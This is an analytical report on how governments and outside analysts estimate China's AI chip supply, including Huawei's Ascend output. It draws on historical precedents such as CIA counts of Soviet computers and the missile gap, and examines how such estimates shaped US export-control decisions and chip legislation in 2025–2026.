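Data from 2026 favour the lower estimates of Huawei's share of the world market. The Wire China reports Epoch's finding that Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter, or half that after adjusting for performance. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that its supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei was far from meeting global demand, which Nvidia had warned it might do.

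Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). His claim is compatible with Huawei's small share of the world market, because Nvidia had lost most of its Chinese sales.

Epoch expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips to provide about 880,000 H100e in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's revenue offers a rough check on the number of chips. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, or $4,000 for 3 million. The lower price is less than half of what Cambricon charged on average in 2025 for a weaker chip.

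Analysts still disagree about how much computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. Feith (2026), citing IFP, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, the top of that range is 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch's estimate. IFP's public estimate is now in the congressional record, where a later reader could mistake it for an official one.

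Commerce's estimate of 200,000 was badly wrong as a prediction of how many Ascend chips Chinese companies would receive in 2025, but it may have been accurate for how many China could make without foreign parts. Heim, a researcher on chip policy, asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if China could produce millions of the chips itself. Huawei's use of smaller dies in the 950 also suggests that SMIC struggled to make the large ones in the 910C, because a defect is more likely to ruin a large die.

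Huawei's plan to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026 does not rule out Commerce's figure of 200,000 chips in 2025 as an estimate of purely Chinese production. Each die in the 950 covers about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 in the 910C, so SMIC could go from 200,000 of the older chips to 750,000 of the newer ones by producing about 2.3 times as much usable silicon. That would be fast growth for one year, but it is possible.

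## Which side was right in older cases where the answer is now known?

Neither governments nor outside analysts have a consistently better record. US intelligence judged the quality of Soviet computers well but often miscounted them, and in the late 1950s it badly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. Outside analysts found China's new missile silos in commercial satellite images in 2021, but in 2011 a Georgetown professor had suggested a Chinese warhead total that was probably about ten times too high.

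The closest precedent for counting AI chips is the effort to count Soviet computers. The United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Soviet Union, while American analysts tried to estimate how many machines the country was making, buying and stealing. Some of their formerly secret reports are now public, as are Soviet production figures.

### How many computers the Soviet Union made

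The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), a secret memorandum, estimated that Soviet factories had made 5,200 digital computers from 1955 to 1969 and about 800 in 1970. For each model, analysts used either scattered production reports or the number of known installations, whichever gave the higher figure. They filled the gaps with guesses based on factory capacity and the dates production began and ended.

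The chief designer of a later Soviet computer family, Przhijalkovskiy, in *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, gives final production totals for many of the same models:

| Models | CIA estimate, built by the end of 1970 | Final total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ural-1 | 460 | 183 |
| Ural-2, -3 and -4 | 560 | 191 |
| Ural-11, -14 and -16 | 530 | 325 |
| BESM-3 and -4 | 280 | 441 |
| Minsk-2, -22 and -23 | 661 | 1,017 |
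| All of these | 2,491 | 2,157 |

The CIA's Ural figures were too high, since they exceed the number ever built. Its BESM and Minsk figures were probably too low, though factories may have built some of the missing machines after 1970. Every row is off by at least a third, but the total is only 15% too high because the errors partly cancel out. A plausible total for AI chips could hide similar errors, which would matter more because the chips differ so much in speed.

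The CIA also counted only 47 of the newer Minsk-32 computers by the end of 1970. Przhijalkovskiy puts the final total at 2,889, and production had ended by late 1975. If the CIA's count was right, the factory would have had to build about 570 a year after 1970. American visitors in 1974 thought it could make only 400 to 500 computers of all kinds a year, so the CIA's count was almost certainly too low.

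The memorandum also drew on a list of 1,220 known installations, which the CIA believed to be about 20% of all the computers the country had produced. That is close to the 25% detection rate that Epoch assumes for smuggled chips. Only 2% of the listed installations were military, and the analysts warned that secrecy had probably made this share too low. They were right to suspect this, since Przhijalkovskiy writes that the Defence Ministry received 20% of the computers in the family he worked on later. The two percentages cover different periods, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

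None of this changed the broad comparison with the United States, which made about 16,000 computers in 1970. Even if the Soviet figure of 800 had been wrong by a factor of two, American output would still have been at least ten times as large.

### When visitors mistook capacity for output

In the 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies built the Ryad, or ES, computers, which copied the design of IBM's System/360. The CIA's confidential report *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that the Soviet Union made 1,370 of them from 1971 to 1975. Przhijalkovskiy gives 1,025 for the Soviet Union and Bulgaria together, so the CIA's estimate was at least a third too high.

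The CIA also gave prices and total values, which imply about 830 of the smaller ES-1020 and 545 of the ES-1030 by the end of 1975. Soviet and Bulgarian factories only ever made 755 ES-1020s and 436 ES-1030s.

The report's appendix shows how this probably happened. American visitors to the Minsk factory in 1974 saw twice as many ES-1020s as Minsk-32s in production. The factory could make 400 to 500 machines a year, so analysts estimated that about 300 were ES-1020s. They knew the factory was phasing out the Minsk-32, so for 1975 they assumed the ES-1020 had taken its place and raised their estimate to about 400. They said they had high confidence in their figures through 1974 but less in those for 1975, which made up half of the total.

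The visitors may have been right about how much the factory could produce. But a factory that is changing models often produces less than its capacity, and Soviet computer makers were short of good components. Some analysts have also mistaken Huawei's capacity for its actual output.

The CIA did better on exports, perhaps because more people could see the computers once they left the country. It counted more than 200 Ryads exported since 1972, most of them to Eastern Europe. Przhijalkovskiy lists 197 sent to partner countries by the end of 1975.

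The CIA's forecast that about 5,000 Ryads would be in use in the Soviet Union by 1980 was also fairly good. Przhijalkovskiy reports that Soviet and Bulgarian factories had made 6,220 by then. Some of those went abroad or stayed in Bulgaria, while about a hundred a year arrived from East Germany, so the forecast was probably somewhat low. The analysts had started from too high a number and then expected too little growth, so their errors partly offset each other.

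There is little sign that institutional interests pushed the count up. The report, subtitled *A Program in Trouble*, argued that Soviet computing was failing to meet its goals, and a lower production figure would have strengthened that argument.

### Judging the quality of Soviet machines

The CIA was more reliable on quality. In 1977 it estimated that a new Soviet computer, the ES-1022, would perform about 100,000 operations a second, and that another, the ES-1033, would perform 150,000 to 200,000. Their actual speeds were 80,000 and 200,000, according to Przhijalkovskiy. But the CIA overestimated the memory of both models by at least a factor of two.

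The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three to more than ten years, depending on the type of equipment, and correctly predicted that it would grow. Przhijalkovskiy writes that Soviet mainframes fell further behind IBM's because the microelectronics industry could not supply the parts, and that this also forced designers to abandon most of a planned group of new models.

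This secret assessment relied partly on public material. It identified memory chips in Soviet catalogues and technical journals, and measured the gap by comparing when American and Soviet customers first received similar civilian products. Quality was easier to judge than quantity because an analyst needs only one machine, or a good description of one, to know what a model can do. The same was true of the teardowns of Huawei's 910C.

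### What an academic could learn from published sources

Seymour Goodman, an American academic, studied Soviet computing from technical journals, newspapers and other published material. In *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), he estimated that the Soviet Union had made "perhaps 3,000" of the M-20 and its successor, the M-220. Przhijalkovskiy gives a final total of 502 for the M-220 and a closely related model, and the CIA had counted 80 M-20s, so Goodman's estimate was probably about five times too high.

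Goodman was more careful about the Ural-11, -14 and -16 computers, doubting that the Soviet Union had made more than 1,000 of them. The true number was 325, so he was correct, but his limit was about three times too high to be much help. The CIA's figure of 530 was closer.

He also wrote that more than 150 BESM-6 computers, which were large scientific machines, had been built by 1977. This was probably right, although the final total is still uncertain. Przhijalkovskiy gives 454, while another page from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum gives 355. Records from the producing country are much better than foreign estimates, but they can still differ from each other by more than a quarter.

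Goodman was too optimistic about the future of the Soviet computer industry. He thought the Soviet Union and its allies had "fairly bright" long-term prospects and together amounted to the world's second-largest computer company. The CIA's more pessimistic view held up better. But Goodman did explain why more machines would not solve the problem. He wrote that the Soviet Union was already making more computers than it could properly support, and that its greatest shortages were in software and customer service.

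On the whole the CIA did better than Goodman, but it had much of the same published material as well as its secret sources, so the comparison gives some idea of what those sources added. They added less on production numbers than one might expect, and some of the most useful secret evidence came from visitors walking through a factory.

### The Farewell documents

US officials were much slower to understand how the Soviet Union was obtaining Western technology. Gus Weiss, who worked on the issue at the White House, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that intelligence agencies in the early 1970s had no instructions to collect information on the subject and few, if any, sources. He says that when he and a few colleagues warned of an organised Soviet effort, intelligence officials told them there was no evidence of one.

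The evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. France told the United States about him in July 1981. The 4,000 KGB documents he supplied described Line X, a KGB unit that had collected thousands of Western documents and product samples since 1970. Vetrov identified more than 200 of the unit's officers and provided over 100 leads to people they had recruited. The unit had met between two thirds and three quarters of its collection targets.

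Weiss's main claim is convincing because it is based on the KGB's own papers, and Western governments used those papers to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. He does have a reason to stress how badly others missed the threat, since he had been warning about it. The figure for targets met is less certain because it may come from officers reporting their own success to their superiors.

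The US government had some knowledge of the Soviet effort before 1981. In its 1977 report, the CIA wrote that the Soviet Union had secretly acquired an unknown number of IBM System/360 computers, and described illegal purchases of manufacturing equipment. Goodman wrote in 1979 that covert efforts to get computer technology had never been more extensive. Neither the CIA nor Goodman could describe the organisation behind the Soviet effort. The known cases were a poor guide to the whole effort, and the same may be true of known cases of chip smuggling.

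In this case institutional habits kept the official estimate low. Nobody had been told to look, and the lack of reports then seemed to justify not looking. After 1981 officials had an incentive to estimate high instead. Reagan officials used the documents to argue that the West was "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*. The documents proved that the theft was extensive, but it is much harder to measure how much it strengthened the Soviet military.

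They also do not give a total for diverted computers. Such a total would have missed much of the benefit anyway, because the CIA judged that IBM's technical information had helped the Ryad's designers more than IBM's hardware had.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. US intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop, who was well connected in Washington, published a forecast of 1,000 by 1961.

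Both estimates were far too high. The United States began to recover film from its Corona spy satellites in August 1960, and the photographs gradually covered the areas where Soviet missiles could be. In June 1961 the main intelligence estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September it had fallen to 10 to 25, and later Russian accounts indicate the true number was lower still.

Analysts based the early estimates largely on what Soviet industry could build if its leaders chose to. They could track the missile's test flights, so they had good evidence that it worked, but they had very little evidence of how many the Soviet Union was deploying. Soviet leaders encouraged the overestimates by boasting about mass production.

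The military services' own interests probably affected their estimates too. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought the Soviet Union had only a few launchers. The lower estimates were much more accurate, but they also suited the services that made them. Knowing each service's interests would have been a reason to distrust all of the estimates, but it wouldn't have shown which was right.

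### Chinese silos and warheads

In June 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, reported that commercial satellite images showed about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in western China. The following month, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field of about 110 silos near Hami. A researcher at a US Air Force institute then identified a third field in Inner Mongolia.

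The Pentagon later counted at least 300 silos across the three fields, so the outside analysts were right. But the government may well have known the locations already. US Strategic Command responded that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along. The analysts' main advantage was that they could publish the images, so anyone could check the count.

Kristensen and Korda's evidence of a large Chinese build-up is more credible because it was politically unhelpful to arms control, which their organisation favours.

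However, the number of silos did not show how many missiles they held. In late 2025 the Pentagon thought that China had loaded more than 100 of the silos, so anyone who had assumed one missile in each would have counted far too many. Images of Chinese data centres have the same weakness, because they show the buildings but not how many chips are inside.

The Georgetown estimate went wrong in a similar way. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a professor and former Pentagon official, and his students published a study of the tunnels in which China hides its missiles. It suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most specialists thought it had a few hundred. The tunnels ran for thousands of kilometres and could have held a large arsenal, but their length was not evidence of how many warheads were inside. Critics traced the 3,000 figure to internet posts from the 1990s that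 had no reliable source.

No outsider has counted China's warheads, so this case is less settled than the others. But the Pentagon put the total in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 in 2024, after a rapid build-up. Independent experts estimate that China has made roughly three tonnes of plutonium for weapons, while Karber's figure of 3,000 warheads would require 12 tonnes at four kilograms each. There is no good evidence that an institution pushed his number up, and poor sources are enough to explain it.

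### Why chips are harder to count

A missile silo does not move, and its construction is visible from space for months. Soviet mainframes were also hard to hide or resell. The ES-1022 needed 108 square metres of floor space, and a few state factories made nearly all the large computers. An analyst who learned those factories' output could estimate most of the national total.

AI chips are small enough to move by air, and dealers can resell them several times. They belong to many private companies, some of which exist only to hide the real buyer. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not chips boxed in a warehouse.

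The Soviet comparison works best for Huawei, because only a few factories make its chips. It is much weaker for smuggled chips, since no single organisation has a record of them all. Even if China opened its archives, there might be no equivalent of Przhijalkovskiy's table.

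## How have secret and public estimates influenced export policy?

A disputed estimate of Huawei's output reportedly helped persuade the White House in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. There is much less evidence that any particular number led to the November 2026 rule on remote access or to the chip bills now before Congress. Officials and lawmakers could support those measures because they knew China was getting restricted chips, even without knowing how many.

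### The H200 decision

The public knows about the White House's reasoning mainly from a Bloomberg story of 9 December 2025, based partly on anonymous sources, about Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system and the company's expected output of "a few million" 910C chips. Both findings supported the argument that if Huawei could soon supply Chinese companies itself, refusing to sell them H200s would cost Nvidia business without depriving China of much computing power.

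The argument depends heavily on the number. IFP estimated that the new policy could allow up to about a million H200s, or a million H100e. The table compares that with three forecasts of what Huawei would make in 2026:

| Forecast | Huawei's output (H100e) | Increase from a million H200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A few million" 910Cs, taken as 3 million | 2.4 million | about 40% |
| Epoch AI, all Ascend chips (published in 2026) | 880,000 | about 115% |
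| SemiAnalysis, 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs (September 2025) | 200,000 to 240,000 | 420% to 500% |

If the White House's figure of "a few million" had been right, the sales would have been a useful supplement to Huawei's chips. But they would have multiplied China's new supply several times over under the SemiAnalysis forecast, which was already public. That forecast turned out to be too low, but it was closer than the White House's figure.

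Bloomberg's account is evidence that the estimate was part of the discussion, but not that it was decisive. President Trump said the US government would take 25% of the revenue from the sales, and Nvidia had been asking for permission to sell more advanced chips. Officials who already favoured the sales may have picked the estimate that suited them.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick three days after the story. In the letter, which the committee published, he accepted that a CloudMatrix outperforms Nvidia's NVL72, but only by using far more chips. He argued that a country's total computing power matters more than the speed of one system, and that China was far behind on that measure.

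All of Moolenaar's evidence was public. He took the chip comparison from an April 2025 SemiAnalysis article about the same two systems. The White House may have taken its comparison from that article, although officials could also have had separate test results. If it did, the two sides used the same source but disagreed about what to measure.

Some of the letter's evidence was weak. Moolenaar wrote that the United States had "roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power", citing Epoch AI. Epoch's figure describes only the large computing clusters in its database, which has poor coverage of China. The database also sorts clusters by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Moolenaar relied on an investment website for a claim about Huawei's next design, the 910D, but Huawei's main new chip in 2026 turned out to be the 950PR.

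He also cited DeepSeek's reported use of smuggled chips as a sign that export controls were working, because they had forced the company to buy chips illicitly. That is a reasonable point, but the same report shows that the controls had failed to keep the chips out. Judging which effect was larger would require an estimate of how many chips were smuggled.

In his letter, Moolenaar asked for a briefing on "the evidence and analysis underlying the H200 decision" by 15 January 2026. That month, BIS still issued the rule allowing the sales. A briefing might not have helped outsiders check the estimate, because officials can brief lawmakers in private and forbid them to repeat classified figures.

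Few chips reached China as a result of the decision. Grunewald estimates that mainland China has about 40,000 H200s, or 1.4% of ChinaTalk's total for the country. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s there by early December 2026.

### What led to the November 2026 rule

Journalists immediately connected the remote-access rule with Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The timing fits, since BIS released the rule within days of major press reports about Megaspeed and on the same day as the government's statement on the investigation.

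But the main ideas were older. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the new rule formally cancels, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control cloud access to restricted chips. In May BIS issued guidance that Chinese-headquartered companies needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*).

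Remote access had been a gap in export controls for years. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips that it could not buy. This problem was obvious even without an estimate of how many chips were rented. Megaspeed probably affected the timing of the government's action more than its content.

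It is also unusual that Commerce said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen such a case. Treasury had already criticised Commerce for failing to restrict Megaspeed, so the White House may have wanted someone else in charge. This would mean the agency with the best records of chip exports did not lead the work on the rule, though its staff may still have supplied information.

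### The evidence in the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by saying that these countries pose "an unacceptable risk of diversion". In the rule's summary and opening list of changes, the bureau does not say how many chips have been diverted, and it cites no case, study or intelligence assessment. It explains the limits on remote access by describing what China could do with the computing power, such as develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage, rather than by estimating how much China rents.

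Public evidence of diversion is good for some of these countries. Malaysia appears in the trade records and in the Gigabyte and Megaspeed cases, Singapore in several investigations, and Thailand in the Supermicro case. The evidence for Indonesia is weaker and consists mostly of a high average price for imported servers. None of the largest public smuggling cases involves Brazil. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have secret intelligence about Brazil, wanted to prevent smugglers from moving there, or had reasons unrelated to diversion.

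BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so it did not have to defend its evidence before acting. Companies and researchers can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. They can mark business information as confidential, and the public then gets a version without it.

### The data that the rule will produce

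The rule should improve official estimates even if it was not based on one. Licence applications and the monthly reports on sales to exempt American companies could together give BIS a nearly complete list of new, lawful sales of advanced chips to the five countries.

Inspectors could use such a list to choose some sites at random. The rule's main provisions do not require BIS to do this, and the bureau would have to find the staff.

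Information on rented chips will improve too. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after buying its chips needs a licence if the volume is large enough, so BIS should learn about changes in use as well as new sales. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres that share work over a network count as one. If an operator rents 300 H100e to a Chinese company at each of four linked sites, each site is below the threshold of about 760 H100e, but the total is 1,200, so the operator needs a licence.

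Several gaps remain:

- Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips for this purpose without appearing in the licence files, and the same chips could also train AI models.
- An exporter needs a licence for a sale to a data centre serving Chinese companies only if it has "knowledge" of that use. A seller deceived by a front company may never apply.
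- The files will say little about rentals that ended before the rule.

Legal uncertainty may make the last gap worse. Morrison Foerster says that in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier remote-access arrangements were lawful. A data-centre operator who fears punishment for an old contract has reason not to volunteer information about it.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), Moolenaar, who had criticised the H200 decision, called the rule "an important step". His statement included no estimate of how much computing power China had been renting.

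### The bills in Congress

Congress is close to passing three chip bills as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. The House approved its version of the act on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Earlier that month, reporters learned that the three bills were due to go into the Senate version (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

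On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire. Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The position on 4 December, with two related bills, was as follows:

| Bill | Main provisions | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block other licences; limits remote access | Agreed for the defence bill; final votes still to come |
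| Chip Security Act | Makes Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Agreed for the defence bill; final votes still to come |
| MATCH Act | Tightens limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment | Agreed for the defence bill; final votes still to come |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives BIS explicit power over cloud access | Passed the House in January 2026; not one of the three |
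| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pays whistleblowers a share of the fines their information leads to | Introduced in 2025; not one of the three |

McGuire expects the three bills in the defence package to pass by the end of the year. That is likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it can still drop individual provisions. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act.

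The Chip Security Act would do the most to help officials count chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren said its purpose is to tag each exported chip "so we can tell what country it goes to". Nvidia has already said it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can support government audits. A legal requirement could also cover other chip makers and customers, and Nvidia could not withdraw it. Neither the Act nor Nvidia's requirement would locate chips that smugglers have already moved, unless those chips still run software that reports their position.

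Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress would also see the planned quantities of chips before they were exported, because lawmakers would have 30 days to decide whether to block a proposed sale. The whistleblower bill could bring in information from employees of dealers and data centres, whom investigators otherwise reach only after they have a suspect.

### What public research contributed

Lawmakers clearly read public research, but it is much harder to show that the research changed a bill. Moolenaar's letter cites SemiAnalysis, TechInsights and Epoch AI. In June 2026, Feith gave the Senate Banking Committee IFP's low forecast of Huawei's output, a month before reports that the three bills would join the defence package. The timing alone doesn't show that the forecast had any effect, because the bills already existed and lawmakers in both parties had supported them for other reasons.

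Estimates should matter more for the MATCH Act than for any other bill. The act would restrict sales of immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and require companies such as the Dutch maker ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines in China. These limits could keep Huawei's output low if a shortage of foreign equipment is holding Chinese factories back. If the factories can already make millions of AI chips, the limits would achieve less, and European and Japanese equipment makers would still lose a lot of business.

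The case for the bills on tracking and whistleblowers depends much less on a national total. Lawmakers can vote to find out where the chips go whether they believe that 25,000 or 500,000 were smuggled. Kessler's case for a bigger BIS budget did not rest on a smuggling total either. Public estimates may still have helped by making the problem seem large enough to spend money on, but that effect is difficult to document.

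### How secret findings reach the debate

Secret estimates affect public arguments even when they are unpublished. Officials use them when they testify, prosecutors use some of the underlying facts in indictments, agencies brief lawmakers on them privately, and individuals tell reporters about them. In each case someone chooses what to release, and that choice can mislead people even when everything released is true.

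Kessler testified that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. That may have been accurate for chips made entirely in China, but a sentence about Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts would have prevented most of the confusion about the estimate.

Indictments mislead in a different way, because prosecutors choose cases they can prove in open court. Suppose smugglers send equal numbers of chips through two countries, but the government has a broker's emails as good evidence for one route and knows of the other only from intercepted calls it will not reveal. Judging by court records, nearly all the smuggling would seem to go through the country with the emails.

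In classified briefings, lawmakers may hear the best available estimate, but they cannot repeat it. Voters then see how their representatives acted but cannot judge the reason. Nor can anyone contradict a member who says the secret evidence is alarming, because other members who heard the same briefing are bound by the same secrecy rules.

Leaks are the easiest to use selectively. The December 2025 account of Huawei's strength supported selling H200s, while the official's claim in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Blackwells helped opponents of the sales. Both accounts could be true, because Huawei could be growing quickly while DeepSeek still preferred Nvidia chips. But a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of what the government believed than a reader who saw only the other.

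In a hypothetical case, five groups of government analysts estimate Huawei's annual output at 300,000, 400,000, 500,000, 900,000 and 2 million chips. An official who favours selling American chips tells a reporter that "US analysts believe Huawei can make 2 million". One group does believe this, but the figure is four times the middle estimate.

Something similar happened in October 2002, before the Iraq war, when the CIA published a short paper on Iraq's weapons based on a longer secret estimate. The CIA acknowledged in the paper that some specialists doubted that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for nuclear centrifuges, but left out that the doubters included the Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts. The doubters were right, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised the CIA for dropping such details.

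### Whether to publish an official estimate

The main argument for publishing an official estimate of China's compute stock is that outsiders could correct it. Commerce's 200,000 figure circulated for months without a definition. If the department had published its method, analysts could have asked within days why the figure excluded chips with Taiwanese processors. They could also have checked the "few million" figure against the memory supply, ideally before the White House made its decision.

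Publishing the estimates would also make officials more accountable. Congress could compare this year's estimate with last year's and ask whether a policy had worked. At present, an administration can emphasise a low estimate when it wants to defend the controls and a high one when it wants a larger budget or a new rule.

Intelligence officers have good reasons to object to publishing secret estimates. A precise figure can expose its source. If the government announced that a laboratory had 4,600 Blackwell chips, and only a few employees knew that number, the laboratory would start looking for an informant. Allies who had shared intelligence might also share less.

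Smugglers could also learn from the details. If a published breakdown showed that investigators had found most of the chips going through Singapore but almost none of those going through Thailand, smugglers would shift their shipments to Thailand. The breakdown could also harm criminal cases by warning suspects before agents seized their records.

An official number could also do damage if it were wrong. Journalists and researchers tend to treat government figures as authoritative, and some might adjust their own estimates towards the official one, leaving fewer independent estimates to check it against. Agencies might also argue for a figure that suited their budgets, as the US military services did during the missile gap debate.

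These objections are much stronger against a detailed breakdown than against a national total. If the United States announced that smugglers had brought in between 400,000 and 900,000 H100e by the end of the previous year, a dealer would learn almost nothing about which routes were safe. China's government would learn roughly how well the United States could count smuggled chips, but a wide, rounded range would limit how much it learned. Publishing an estimate of Huawei's output would carry even less risk, because private firms already sell teardowns and forecasts.

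The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, which Congress requires, is a precedent for publishing estimates of foreign data-centre chips. The report has included estimates of Chinese nuclear warheads, a far more sensitive subject, without naming the spies or showing the best satellite images behind them. Outside experts can still compare the totals with their own work and argue about the differences.

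A rounded national range seems worth publishing if the government says whether it includes undetected smuggling, rented chips and Chinese chips with foreign parts. Leaving out any of these could change the total by hundreds of thousands of H100e. The government should also report any serious disagreement among agencies. Details about routes, companies and sources could go in a secret annex for Congress, which often asks for intelligence assessments with such an annex.
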